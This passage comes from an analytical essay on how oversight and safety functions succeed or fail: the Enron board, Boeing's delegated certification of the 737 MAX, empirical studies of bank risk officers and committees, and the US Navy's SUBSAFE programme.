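Andersen did share some of its worries with the audit committee, telling it once or twice a year from 1999 that some of Enron's accounting was high risk. Duncan wrote in his notes for the February 1999 meeting that many of the practices "push limits", and a colleague confirmed through a lawyer that Duncan had told the committee this. The committee's chairman did not remember those words, but he remembered hearing that the deals were complex and that Andersen was comfortable with them. Because Andersen's warnings came with a clean opinion, they were easy to hear as reassurance.

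### The directors' defence

All 13 directors whom the Senate subcommittee interviewed rejected the Powers report's conclusion that the board had failed in its oversight. They said they had reasonably relied on Andersen, Vinson & Elkins and Enron's managers, and that nobody can fix a problem that other people are hiding. Winokur added that being a director is a part-time job.

The evidence partly supports this. Fastow told the finance committee in May 2000 that LJM2 expected a return of about 18% a year, and in October he showed his own investors a figure of 51%. He also said he spent only about three hours a week on the partnerships. Powers and Troubh accepted that the board could not be blamed for failing to act on facts that managers withheld.

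But the directors also failed to follow up on what they did know. According to the presentation that gave the 18% figure, LJM2 had also brought Enron more than $2 billion of funds in six months. No director asked how Fastow had done this in three hours a week. The Senate subcommittee concluded that the board had knowingly allowed the risky accounting. It also questioned the directors' independence, because several of them, or institutions they worked for, received money from Enron beyond their directors' fees.

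Powers and Troubh were kinder about the board's motives, calling the controls a "genuine effort" to protect Enron. That is believable, because the directors kept adding to them. In practice, though, the controls were close to ceremonial, a paper program in the Justice Department's later phrase. The chapter in Baird and Picker describes no partnership deal that Causey or Buy blocked.

Powers and Troubh thought the board should have refused at the start, because a conflict of interest that needed so many controls was not worth having. But even after the bankruptcy, most of the directors told the Senate subcommittee that they would support a similar arrangement at another company if it had appropriate approvals and controls.

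## Boeing's delegated safety oversight and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an American-built airliner before it can carry passengers, but it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve parts of the design on its behalf. This is called delegated certification. Boeing had about 1,500 of these delegates around the time it developed the 737 MAX, a new version of its best-selling airliner. Two of the new aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

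Like the executives who reviewed Enron's deals, Boeing's delegates worked for the company they were checking. But they also had a formal duty to the regulator, which should have made them harder to ignore. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes in detail how they used that position. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Boeing disputes parts of it, but it quotes many of the company's own emails.

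### How delegated certification works

The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years, and most foreign regulators do something similar. The FAA delegates because its staff is limited, aircraft keep getting more complicated, and the engineers who know most about a new flight computer usually work for the company building the aircraft.

The manufacturer first applies for a type certificate, which approves the design, and sets out how it will show that each part meets the rules. The FAA decides which items to check itself and which to delegate. In principle, it keeps anything new or critical to safety and delegates familiar, low-risk work. The manufacturer's engineers then run tests and analyses. For a delegated item, a delegate examines the results and decides whether the design complies. Finally, the FAA reviews the delegates' work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and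 issues the certificate. The FAA remains responsible for the decision, including for the items it delegated.

The division of work between the FAA and a manufacturer can change during certification. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. These included safety documents on the software that later contributed to both crashes, which the FAA had originally kept to handle itself.

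Before 2005 the FAA appointed its delegates individually. Some were independent consultants and others worked for manufacturers, but each had a regular contact at the FAA. In 2005 the FAA created the Organization Designation Authorization programme, which took full effect in 2009. Under this programme, the FAA authorised the company, and an experienced company such as Boeing could choose its own delegates with little FAA involvement. Boeing's managers and advisers stood between the delegates and the FAA's specialists, partly to reduce the number of questions the specialists received.

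Boeing paid and supervised its delegates. Manufacturers had always paid the delegates they employed, so that conflict of interest was not new. The new programme mainly changed who chose the delegates and whom they talked to. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had gone.

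The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff. Only 24 were engineers, six of them senior, so there was one engineer for about every 60 delegates. The engineers did not have to examine every delegate's work, but besides overseeing the delegates they had to do the certification tasks that the FAA had kept, across five families of aircraft.

### One sensor and a stronger system

Boeing announced the 737 MAX in August 2011 because Airbus was taking its customers with a more fuel-efficient aircraft, the A320neo. According to Larcker and Tayan's *Boeing 737 MAX*, the 737 sits too low to the ground for larger engines to fit under the wings. Boeing mounted them further forward, and this gave the aircraft a tendency to pitch upwards. If the nose rises too far, the wings stop producing enough lift and the aircraft stalls. Boeing could have changed the airframe, but it chose a software fix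 called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

MCAS relied on a sensor near the nose that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high, the software moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. It could activate repeatedly, so one faulty sensor could make it keep pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

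A second sensor can make misfires much rarer. Suppose a sensor reads falsely high on one flight in 100,000. Software that relies on one sensor will misfire at about that rate. If the software acts only when two sensors agree, and the sensors fail independently, it will misfire on about one flight in 10 billion. Software that requires agreement won't work when one sensor has failed. Real sensors are not fully independent, since ice or bad maintenance can affect both, but even a much smaller improvement would have been valuable on the 737 MAX.

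MCAS was originally a fairly gentle system for certain high-speed turns. Boeing later found that the aircraft needed help to meet the FAA's stall requirements at low speed. In March 2016 Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief engineer, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more authority to move the stabiliser at low speeds. Boeing did not then reassess the system or analyse what would happen if one or more parts failed. Teal later told the committee's staff that he had approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS depended on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. He had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

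The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a faulty replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to switch off power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain did not report this step. On 29 October 2018 a different crew took off in the same aircraft, and MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a faulty reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed, killing all 157 people on board. According to Larcker and Tayan, the Ethiopian crew switched the system off, but the forces on the tail were too strong for them to level the aircraft by hand.

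Poor maintenance contributed to the Lion Air crash, and critics have questioned the skill of both crews, but an aircraft should be able to survive a broken sensor. The first three safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) summary of its 737 MAX review were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabiliser.

### The hazard rating and the ten-second test

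Manufacturers rate each possible failure by how much harm it could do, and a higher rating brings stricter design requirements. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". The rating depended on pilots quickly recognising and correcting the problem, and FAA guidance assumed that they would respond within four seconds.

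Boeing had evidence against this assumption. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a flight simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". One slow response is a very small sample, but it was a good reason to test more pilots, especially after the redesign made MCAS stronger.

The finding appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four delegates knew of it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said that it had no record of sharing the documents and that no rule required it to.

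The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process for the 737 MAX. The failure was largely one of means-ends decoupling, in which an organization follows its procedures but the procedures don't achieve their purpose. The process allowed engineers to assess changes to an old design one at a time, with little analysis of how the changes would interact. That kind of assessment could easily miss the danger of MCAS, which linked a sensor, a computer, the tail and the pilots' reactions.

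The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by specialists from the FAA, NASA and the regulators of nine other countries or regions, found that Boeing had not updated some certification documents as MCAS changed. It also found that Boeing never evaluated MCAS as a complete system in the documents it submitted. An FAA engineer could have read these documents carefully and still misunderstood what MCAS did.

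### What the delegates knew and what reached the FAA

In mid-2013 a group of Boeing employees discussed how to describe MCAS to outsiders. According to the minutes, if they emphasised that it was new, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to call it MCAS inside Boeing and to describe it externally as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system, and a delegate agreed. Boeing later pointed out that it had told the FAA about MCAS many times, by name, and had called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had not hidden the software's existence, but objected to how Boeing had described it. The inspector general also found that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of Speed Trim that would activate only in limited conditions, and that the FAA had therefore not examined it closely.

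Delegates sometimes saw the danger in MCAS. In December 2015 one asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test pilot had struggled against repeated activations, a delegate raised concerns about the repetition and about faulty sensor readings, two of the main causes of the crashes more than two years later. Boeing's test pilots and other colleagues discounted the concerns. Boeing decided there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. When another engineer asked whether the repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied that he didn't think so, although he noticed that a pilot could end up fighting the system.

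An investigator testing a safety function should look for objections like the one raised in June 2016. Someone with the relevant expertise had correctly identified the problem nine months before the FAA certified the aircraft. The delegate did not take the objection to the FAA. The objection led to a slight design change, but MCAS still relied on one sensor and could still activate repeatedly.

No specific rule required delegates to report such concerns, and Boeing's procedures let them contact the FAA's office directly only for technical help in understanding an approved method of showing compliance. A delegate who had lost an argument at Boeing therefore had no ordinary way to take it to the FAA. In February 2016 another delegate complained of a "crisis in confidence" because some Boeing groups' plans had so little detail that the FAA could not know what it was accepting.

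The FAA's test pilots learned of the MCAS redesign because it affected flights they took part in, but they failed to tell the other FAA offices. The office that oversaw Boeing and the group responsible for pilot training did not hear of it until after the Lion Air crash. On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing approved the redesign, Boeing asked the training group for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The group agreed, and most pilots did not know that the system existed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the request with its approval of the redesign.

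In August 2017, after the aircraft had entered service, Boeing noticed that the cockpit alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the fleet. A delegate agreed that Boeing could postpone the repair until 2020, and by the time of the Lion Air crash Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but the approved design required a working one on every aircraft, so postponing the repair was a plain case of policy-practice decoupling.

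The committee started from two crashes and looked for what had gone wrong, so it was unlikely to find designs that Boeing had fixed because a delegate objected. Boeing had 1,500 delegates, so there may have been many such fixes. The committee's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that the delegates did not constrain Boeing's decisions about MCAS in the ways that mattered most.

### Pressure on the delegates

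In 2016 Boeing surveyed its delegates, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. Of those who replied, 39% perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee describes the 39% inconsistently, saying in one passage that they had "experienced" undue pressure and in another that they had perceived "potential" pressure, which is a weaker claim. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to reply. But managers have little reason to press someone for an approval they don't need, so the survey suggests that the delegates' approvals mattered to Boeing and that many delegates did not feel entirely free to withhold them.

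Boeing had strong reasons to want those approvals quickly and with few design changes. In December 2011 it agreed to cut the price of each 737 MAX it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing almost $400 million. Avoiding simulator training became a design objective. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's proposal for an additional airspeed check, partly because of its cost and partly because it could have led to more training. Leverkuhn's team also kept a countdown clock in a conference room. He called it an "excitement generator" and said the team should be thorough but had a schedule to meet.

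Regulators already knew about the conflict of interest. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, Boeing paid $12 million to resolve 13 FAA enforcement matters and faced up to $24 million more if it did not improve. The FAA had found delegates representing Boeing's interests instead of the FAA's, and Boeing agreed in the settlement that the two most senior people in the delegates' unit "will not advocate" for the company. Boeing's survey later that year suggests that the promise did not solve the problem. The fine was also small for a company whose gross profit reached nearly $20 billion in 2018.

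In June 2019 and March 2020, the FAA told Boeing of two further investigations of the delegates' unit, which the press linked to undue pressure. In a July 2020 letter, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) encouraged the FAA to pursue them vigorously. HSToday later reported that Boeing would pay $1.21 million to settle two cases of alleged pressure on delegates. These cases show that the FAA could detect and punish some interference. But in 2021 the Department of Transportation OIG still concluded that the unit's structure at Boeing did not ensure that delegates were independent enough. A Senate Commerce Committee document based partly on whistleblowers' accounts also described undue pressure as a continuing problem.

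### The case for delegation

Under delegated oversight, US airlines had one passenger death from 2010 to 2018 while operating more than ten million flights a year. In 2018 four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, so extensive delegation does not make disaster inevitable. The Joint Authorities Technical Review held that the amount of delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays closely involved, but it judged that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

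To keep the work in-house, the FAA would have needed hundreds more engineers, many of whom would have known less about the aircraft than the people they were checking. Delegates also see problems early, when a design is cheap to change. In 2015, for example, a delegate raised the problem of the single sensor.

Critics reply that the safety record made people complacent. Most of those flights were on older designs, many of whose faults were already known, and the figures do not separate the effect of delegation from the effects of better engines or pilot training. They are therefore weak evidence of whether the process would catch a flaw in new software. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, three unions representing its staff warned that it was moving engineers away from checking designs early and towards auditing them afterwards. They thought audits were unlikely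 to find unsafe features and that large numbers of aircraft might enter service before anyone noticed a problem. This is roughly what happened with MCAS, although the reorganisation they criticised took effect only after the certification.

The FAA's independence was also in doubt. Its managers had overruled its technical experts and sided with Boeing over the 737 MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. In a survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff that ended in February 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency did not delegate certification work appropriately. Only a quarter of the staff replied, so the figure may overstate the discontent, but the respondents knew the system well. If senior FAA managers were inclined to agree with Boeing, taking tasks back from the delegates would not have been enough to make oversight independent.

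Better communication would probably have helped more than simply delegating less. A delegate who could call an FAA engineer without going through Boeing's managers might have told the FAA about the single sensor. The FAA would still have had to understand the warning and act on it.

### The door plug and the return of Boeing's authority

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel filling an unused exit, blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, and the accident did not involve MCAS. The National Transportation Safety Board found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts for a repair and had not put them back. Boeing had a procedure for recording the removal of parts, but nobody made the required record. In 2025 the board blamed Boeing for failing to give its workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to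 follow the procedure consistently, and also criticised the FAA's inspections.

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, wrote to its general manager that pressure to meet the schedule was harming quality. He said he was hesitant to put his own family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met five weeks later, Pierson suggested that the armed forces would have stopped production in that situation. According to Pierson, the manager replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing continued to increase production.

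In February 2024 an expert panel that Congress had ordered after the two crashes published its review of Boeing's safety culture. The panel had done much of its work before the door-plug accident. It found that Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff had very different views of its safety culture. It also found that Boeing had reorganised the management of its delegates, which reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still punish a delegate through decisions about pay or the order of layoffs.

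The FAA soon alleged a case of the kind the panel had worried about. In September 2025 it proposed fines of about $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Among other things, it alleged that a Boeing employee from outside the delegates' unit had pressed a delegate to approve a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the delegate had already decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. If the allegation is right, the delegate had correctly identified the problem, but Boeing's new structure had not prevented the pressure.

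Besides approving designs, delegates can issue an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The FAA stopped Boeing's delegates from issuing these certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From 29 September 2025 it let them do so again for some of these aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA taking alternate weeks. The FAA can therefore compare its inspectors' findings with the delegates'. If its inspectors keep finding faults that the delegates do not report in their own weeks, the delegates are probably missing something or staying silent.

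### Values and structure

Early in 2025 Boeing's chief executive began a campaign to change the company's culture. He told staff, "Changing our culture starts with each of us." A working group wrote five new values: safety and quality, people focus, trust, ownership and innovation.

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who has written a book about the 737 MAX, argues in *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change* (2025) that this approach gets the cause wrong. In his view, an organisation's culture grows out of its employees' shared practices rather than their personal values, and those practices depend on how the organisation is set up. He argues that a company that wants quality should employ enough quality staff, have them report to a senior executive instead of the local business manager, and reward good work, and that the attitudes will follow. He also thinks that asking every employee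 to change the culture takes responsibility away from the chief executive, who is the one able to change the structure.

Hopkins proposes a reporting system in which employees would put concerns in writing without first having to decide whether they were serious enough. Each report would go automatically to the employee's supervisor, a more senior manager and a central safety office whose head reported to the chief executive. The supervisor would have to reply, and all the recipients would see the answer. The central office would assess the risk in every report. Every three months, each site would give a substantial cash prize for the most useful report, so that people learned to look for serious hazards instead of sending in as many reports as possible. Boeing would guarantee that nobody suffered for making a report.

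Hopkins draws on research into organisations that handle dangerous technology with unusually few accidents, but he offers no trial of his system at Boeing. The record of the 737 MAX still gives his diagnosis some support. The delegates who questioned MCAS in 2015 and 2016 already cared about safety, and better values would not have given them another way to raise the problem when their colleagues dismissed it. Under Hopkins's system, the June 2016 concern would have reached a safety office outside the 737 MAX programme, and someone there might have noticed that nobody had analysed the failure of a single sensor.

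The safety office might also have accepted the test pilots' assurances, as others at Boeing did. Its influence would depend largely on whether its head could delay an aircraft, but Hopkins says only that the office needs "real authority". His system also would not send any reports to the FAA. A chief executive determined to meet a delivery date could still overrule the safety office, and the regulator might never hear about the disagreement.

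## Evidence from many banks and from safety functions that held

People study Enron, Boeing and banks such as Lehman because they failed, so cases like these can't show how often safety functions fail, or whether firms where nothing went wrong had the same weaknesses. Researchers call this selection on failure.

Data on ordinary banks show how easily looking only at failed banks can mislead. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) has annual data on the risk functions of 72 large American banks from 1994 to 2009. In about 69% of the observations, the board committee that oversaw risk had no independent director with experience in finance. An investigator who found such a committee at a collapsed bank might well list it among the causes, although most banks had one. By 2008 all 72 banks also had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, so having one could not distinguish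 the banks that did badly from the rest.

An inquiry into a collapse can show that the failed bank had a weakness, but judging how well that weakness predicts failure also requires counting the surviving banks that had it. Suppose that 10% of banks fail and that every failing bank has an inexperienced risk committee. If 69% of the surviving banks also have inexperienced committees, a bank with such a committee has about a 14% chance of failing, not much above the 10% average. If only 10% of the survivors have them, the chance is about 53%.

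### Banks that appointed a chief risk officer

In the early 2000s, American regulators responded to corporate scandals with new rules, and many banks promoted their risk experts to the new post of chief risk officer. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017), in *The Hazards of Expert Control*, asked why the same banks then bought so many new, untested derivatives. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or whether a borrower repays a loan.

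Pernell and her colleagues examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskier kinds, such as swaps and credit derivatives. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

Pernell and her colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that risk managers had come to see their job as maximising "risk-adjusted returns", the profit a bank makes for the risk it takes. They had lost influence during the boom of the 1990s, when few people feared a catastrophe, and had responded by presenting themselves as experts in maximising these returns. On this view, unused room below a risk limit is a waste. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that risk officers saw derivatives as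 a way to bring risk up to the edge of what was allowed. The second explanation is moral licensing, in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to do something less responsible. Once a bank had a senior executive in charge of risk, its trading desk managers may have worried less about policing themselves.

The cause could also run the other way, because a bank that planned to expand its derivatives business would have had good reason to appoint a chief risk officer. Ellul and Yerramilli's data give this some support, since banks in their sample with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions the following year. The contrast with futures and forwards makes it less likely that banks with risk officers just did more of everything, but a bank moving into unfamiliar products would have particular reason to want an expert.

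Derivatives are also an imperfect measure of danger, since a bank can use them to protect itself. Canadian banks appointed chief risk officers too but had far less trouble with derivatives in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, so the appointment alone cannot have caused the damage. Pernell calls this difference a puzzle and wonders whether the Canadian officers saw their job differently or had stricter bosses.

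### Banks that gave the officer more standing

Ellul and Yerramilli tried to measure how much the risk function mattered inside a bank. They built an index from six facts in the bank's public filings. Four concern the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was an executive, whether the officer was among the five best-paid people there, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with financial experience and whether it met more often than average. They set the weights with a statistical method called principal component analysis, so they did not have to decide which fact mattered most.

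Their main measure of danger was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. For the average bank this was 4.7%. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had tail risk 5.4% lower the next year, or 13.2% lower when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time. Those percentages are proportions of the 4.7%, so the average fall on those days would have been modestly smaller, at about 4.4% or 4.1%.

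The banks with stronger functions in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and smaller falls on their worst days in 2007 and 2008. They also seemed at first to have held fewer risky mortgage securities, which were the risk that a good function should have limited. But this result disappeared once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many of them.

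A cautious bank may choose both a strong risk function and low risk, in which case the function would explain little of the low risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found signs of this. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them any faster than other banks, so their attitude to risk seems to have been rather fixed.

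To get around the problem, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for something that would strengthen a bank's risk function without otherwise affecting its risk. They used the average improvement in risk functions between 1998 and 2000 at other banks of similar size, because size strongly affects how strong a bank's risk function is. Stronger functions were still linked to lower tail risk. The method works only if the other banks' improvements were not connected to a bank's later risk in any other way, and banks of similar size often have similar businesses and the same supervisors. The researchers say it is very difficult to tell the two explanations apart, and claim only that changes in banks' appetite for risk cannot account for the whole result.

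Share prices are also hard to interpret, because investors who see a well-paid risk officer and a busy committee may be less likely to sell in a panic, even if the officer has changed nothing. Meyer and Rowan would have expected this. But these banks also had a lower level of bad loans, which is harder to explain by appearances alone.

### Banks that had no choice

In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 later created something closer to an experiment. It led to rules requiring listed banks with at least $10 billion of assets to have a risk committee of the board, and those with at least $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. In *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) used data on 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to study what happened when banks had to comply.

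They compared banks that lacked the committee or officer in 2010 with banks that already had one. The estimated effect of the requirement is

(change in risk at the banks that had to adopt) − (change in risk at the banks that had already adopted).

Subtracting the second change removes whatever affected all banks alike, such as the end of the financial crisis. The researchers measured risk mainly by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day.

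Risk fell at both the 14 banks that had to set up a committee and the 38 that already had one, but it fell no further in the first group. A second comparison, of banks just above and just below the $10 billion line, found no significant effect either. But risk at the four banks that had to appoint a chief risk officer ended up about 23% higher, relative to the typical bank, than expected from the comparison with 19 other banks.

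Risk may still have fallen at those four banks, because the calculation compares their change in risk with the change at the other banks. If volatility fell from 2.5% to 1.4% at the banks that had to appoint an officer, and from 3% to 1.5% at the others, the calculation would show an increase of 0.4 percentage points, since the first group improved by 1.1 points and the second by 1.5. Something like this may have happened, because risk rose more during the crisis at the banks that already had a committee or an officer, so it had further to fall afterwards. When Balasubramanyan and colleagues left out 2008 and 2009, the result for chief risk officers was no longer statistically significant.

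Four banks are too few to conclude much either way, and even a study of 14 could easily miss a moderate benefit. The study is better evidence that compulsory committees made no large difference. It doesn't show whether banks that choose to have a committee become safer. The researchers could check from public documents that a committee existed, met every quarter and had an independent chair, but not whether its members understood risk management. They did find one clear change, which was that banks used the word "risk" in their filings nearly twice as often, on average 322 times in 2015 compared with 170 in 2005.

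### How the results can all be true

| Study | Banks | Comparison | Result | Main doubt about the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pernell and colleagues | 157, from 1995 to 2010 | With and without a chief risk officer | More new derivatives at banks with one | Banks expanding into derivatives may have created the post |
| Ellul and Yerramilli | 72, from 1995 to 2010 | Stronger and weaker risk functions | Tail risk 5.4% to 13.2% lower for each standard deviation of strength | Cautious banks may choose both strong functions and low risk |
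| Balasubramanyan and colleagues | 94, from 2005 to 2015 | Forced to adopt and already adopted | No clear effect of committees; 23% higher risk with officers, but not without the crisis years | Very few banks had to change |

These studies define "having a risk function" differently, so their results need not conflict. Pernell and colleagues and Balasubramanyan and colleagues mostly asked whether a post or committee existed. Ellul and Yerramilli asked how senior and well paid the risk officer was and how active the board was. All their banks had a risk officer by 2008, so the differences between banks in the last years of their data came from seniority, pay and board activity. A bank can create a post to satisfy its supervisors and leave the traders in charge, and Ellul and Yerramilli name this as the main alternative to their own hypothesis. Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that other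 aspects of risk management may matter more than having the post.

Other research that Balasubramanyan and colleagues cite fits this reading. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid found that bank shares did better in 2007 and 2008 where the chief risk officer reported to the board, but having a risk committee made no difference. Hines and Peters studied financial firms that voluntarily set up risk committees between 1994 and 2008 and judged the committees' effect to be largely symbolic.

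Power is only part of the explanation. Pernell says banks gave their new risk officers much more power, and she thinks the officers used it to promote derivatives. If she is right, giving such an officer higher pay and a position close to the chief executive would make matters worse. Both studies can still be correct, because they measured different dangers. In Ellul and Yerramilli's data, a strong risk function before the crisis did not predict how many derivatives a bank traded during it, and banks that traded more derivatives did not have higher tail risk.

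Nobody has yet identified which feature of a bank's risk management reduces its risk. When Ellul and Yerramilli replaced their index with separate measures of the risk officer's relative pay and the board's oversight, and compared each bank with itself over time, neither measure predicted tail risk. A director can't conclude from this research that raising the risk officer's pay would make a bank safer.

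### Banks that cut their mortgage exposure early

The mortgage crisis hit many banks at once, so regulators could compare how their risk functions coped. In late 2007, supervisors from France, Germany, Switzerland, Britain and the United States sent a long questionnaire to 11 of the largest banks and securities firms and then met their senior managers. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008) describes what the more successful firms had done, without naming them.

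Most of the losses came from securities backed by American subprime mortgages, loans to borrowers with poor credit. Banks pooled the mortgages, pooled the resulting securities again, and sold claims on the pool that were ranked by who would be paid first. The safest claims, called super-senior, would lose money only after all the others had. Rating agencies gave these claims their top grade, and some banks kept very large amounts of them.

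At some firms, managers had raised their concerns with senior management by the summer of 2006, which gave the firms up to a year to sell or hedge while it was still fairly cheap. Senior management at other firms did not discuss the problem until 2007, when it was becoming too late. The supervisors also noticed a third group that recognised the extra risk and accepted it, so a better warning system would not have helped those firms.

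The more successful firms distrusted the rating agencies and employed their own people to value the securities. Once the trouble began, some sold a small part of a holding to find out what price it would get. Enron's approval sheets required no such test. Some of the successful firms also used what their consumer lending staff knew about missed payments to decide how many mortgage securities to hold. At less successful firms, one department could see that lending standards were falling while another kept buying mortgage securities.

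The successful firms also kept to their limits more strictly as conditions changed. They charged each department for the cash it might need in an emergency, which made a risky business look less profitable from the start. At some of the firms with larger losses, staff may have "freely exceeded" the limits on the size of the balance sheet. Lehman's managers had instead raised the bank's limits, with much the same effect.

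The risk function seems to have been formally independent at all 11 firms. The supervisors looked for problems with this independence and reported that nobody had cited any. At the firms that avoided large losses, risk managers had authority and also dealt directly and often with the heads of the business. At the firms in more difficulty, risk managers had less contact with them.

This is better evidence than a single collapse provides, but when the supervisors asked about management, they already knew which firms had lost money. People at a profitable firm may remember a "robust dialogue" that they would have called an argument if the bet had gone wrong. Luck must also have played a part. The Senior Supervisors Group warned that its findings rested on supervisors' judgement and that the turmoil was not over. Lehman failed six months later. In a second report in October 2009, the supervisors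 still found underlying weaknesses in governance and incentives despite recent progress, according to the New York Fed's *Senior Supervisors Group Issues Report on Risk Management Practices* (2009).

### How risk officers gain or lose influence

Regular contact with the business could also lead to a risk officer being captured by it. The accounting researcher Anette Mikes spent years studying how risk staff handle this. Her paper *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count* (2011) draws on detailed studies of two banks and 53 interviews with risk staff at five others.

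At a bank that Mikes calls Fraser Bank, the risk staff were what she terms quantitative enthusiasts. They measured each type of risk and combined the results into one figure for "economic capital", an estimate of the largest loss the bank was likely to suffer, such as a loss it would exceed in only one year out of a hundred. They could calculate this for a product, a department or the whole bank, and use it to judge how well each part performed. When a crisis cast doubt on the figures, they revised their methods and extended them to new kinds of risk.

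The staff at the other bank, Goethebank, were sceptics. They measured individual risks but thought that many important uncertainties could not be reduced to a number. They gave senior managers alternative scenarios and their own opinions about what might go wrong.

Mikes found that each approach had a drawback. Few others could follow the enthusiasts' methods, which helped the enthusiasts establish a separate and independent department with some control over the business. But they had little to contribute when managers discussed strategic questions that nobody could measure, and some did not seem to want to take part. The sceptics had less mystique, and they deliberately left the boundary between themselves and the business vague so that they could influence decisions while people were still making them.

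Another paper on the role, *Risk Management at Crunch Time*, describes a similar split between risk officers who act as strategic advisers and those who act as strategic controllers. It warns that outsiders may expect one when the bank has the other. A regulator may assume that the risk officer controls limits when the officer only gives advice.

The fieldwork explains how influence works, but it is weaker evidence of what influence achieves. Seven banks are a small sample, and Mikes did not set out to test whether the sceptics' banks lost less money. A sceptic with good relationships could also be easier to persuade than an enthusiast with a hard number. Still, her account makes the supervisors' finding easier to understand, as it describes how a risk department can be independent because nobody in the business needs to speak to it.

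### The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme

SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, gives its safety staff a more formal kind of power. It began after the submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003), given to a congressional committee, explains how the programme works. Sullivan was in charge of its technical requirements, so he was well informed but hardly neutral.

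The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to the full pressure of the sea. At her last overhaul, the shipyard tested only 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, because the tests were not allowed to delay the vessel. It found that 14% of those were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the submarine's joints might have been substandard. The Navy believes that at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine room.

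The Navy immediately restricted how deep all its submarines could dive, and created SUBSAFE within two months. According to NAVSEA, the naval command that runs the programme, there had been no proper guide to submarine safety before then. The programme aims only to keep water out of the submarine and to make sure it can surface if water gets in. It does not cover weapons, fire or the reactor, which have their own safety programmes.

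Three groups at the Navy's headquarters share the work. Programme managers build and repair the submarines and are responsible for cost and schedule. Technical authorities set the standards, and only they can approve a departure from one. A separate safety and quality office audits the shipyards, the fleet and headquarters itself. Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, the programme manager must assemble evidence that it meets the requirements, and both the technical authority and the safety office must approve it. The manager then presents it to a senior certifying official, who checks that everyone has agreed and deals with any dissenting opinions. A further review follows the sea trials. A programme manager who is running late therefore cannot grant a waiver or certify the submarine alone.

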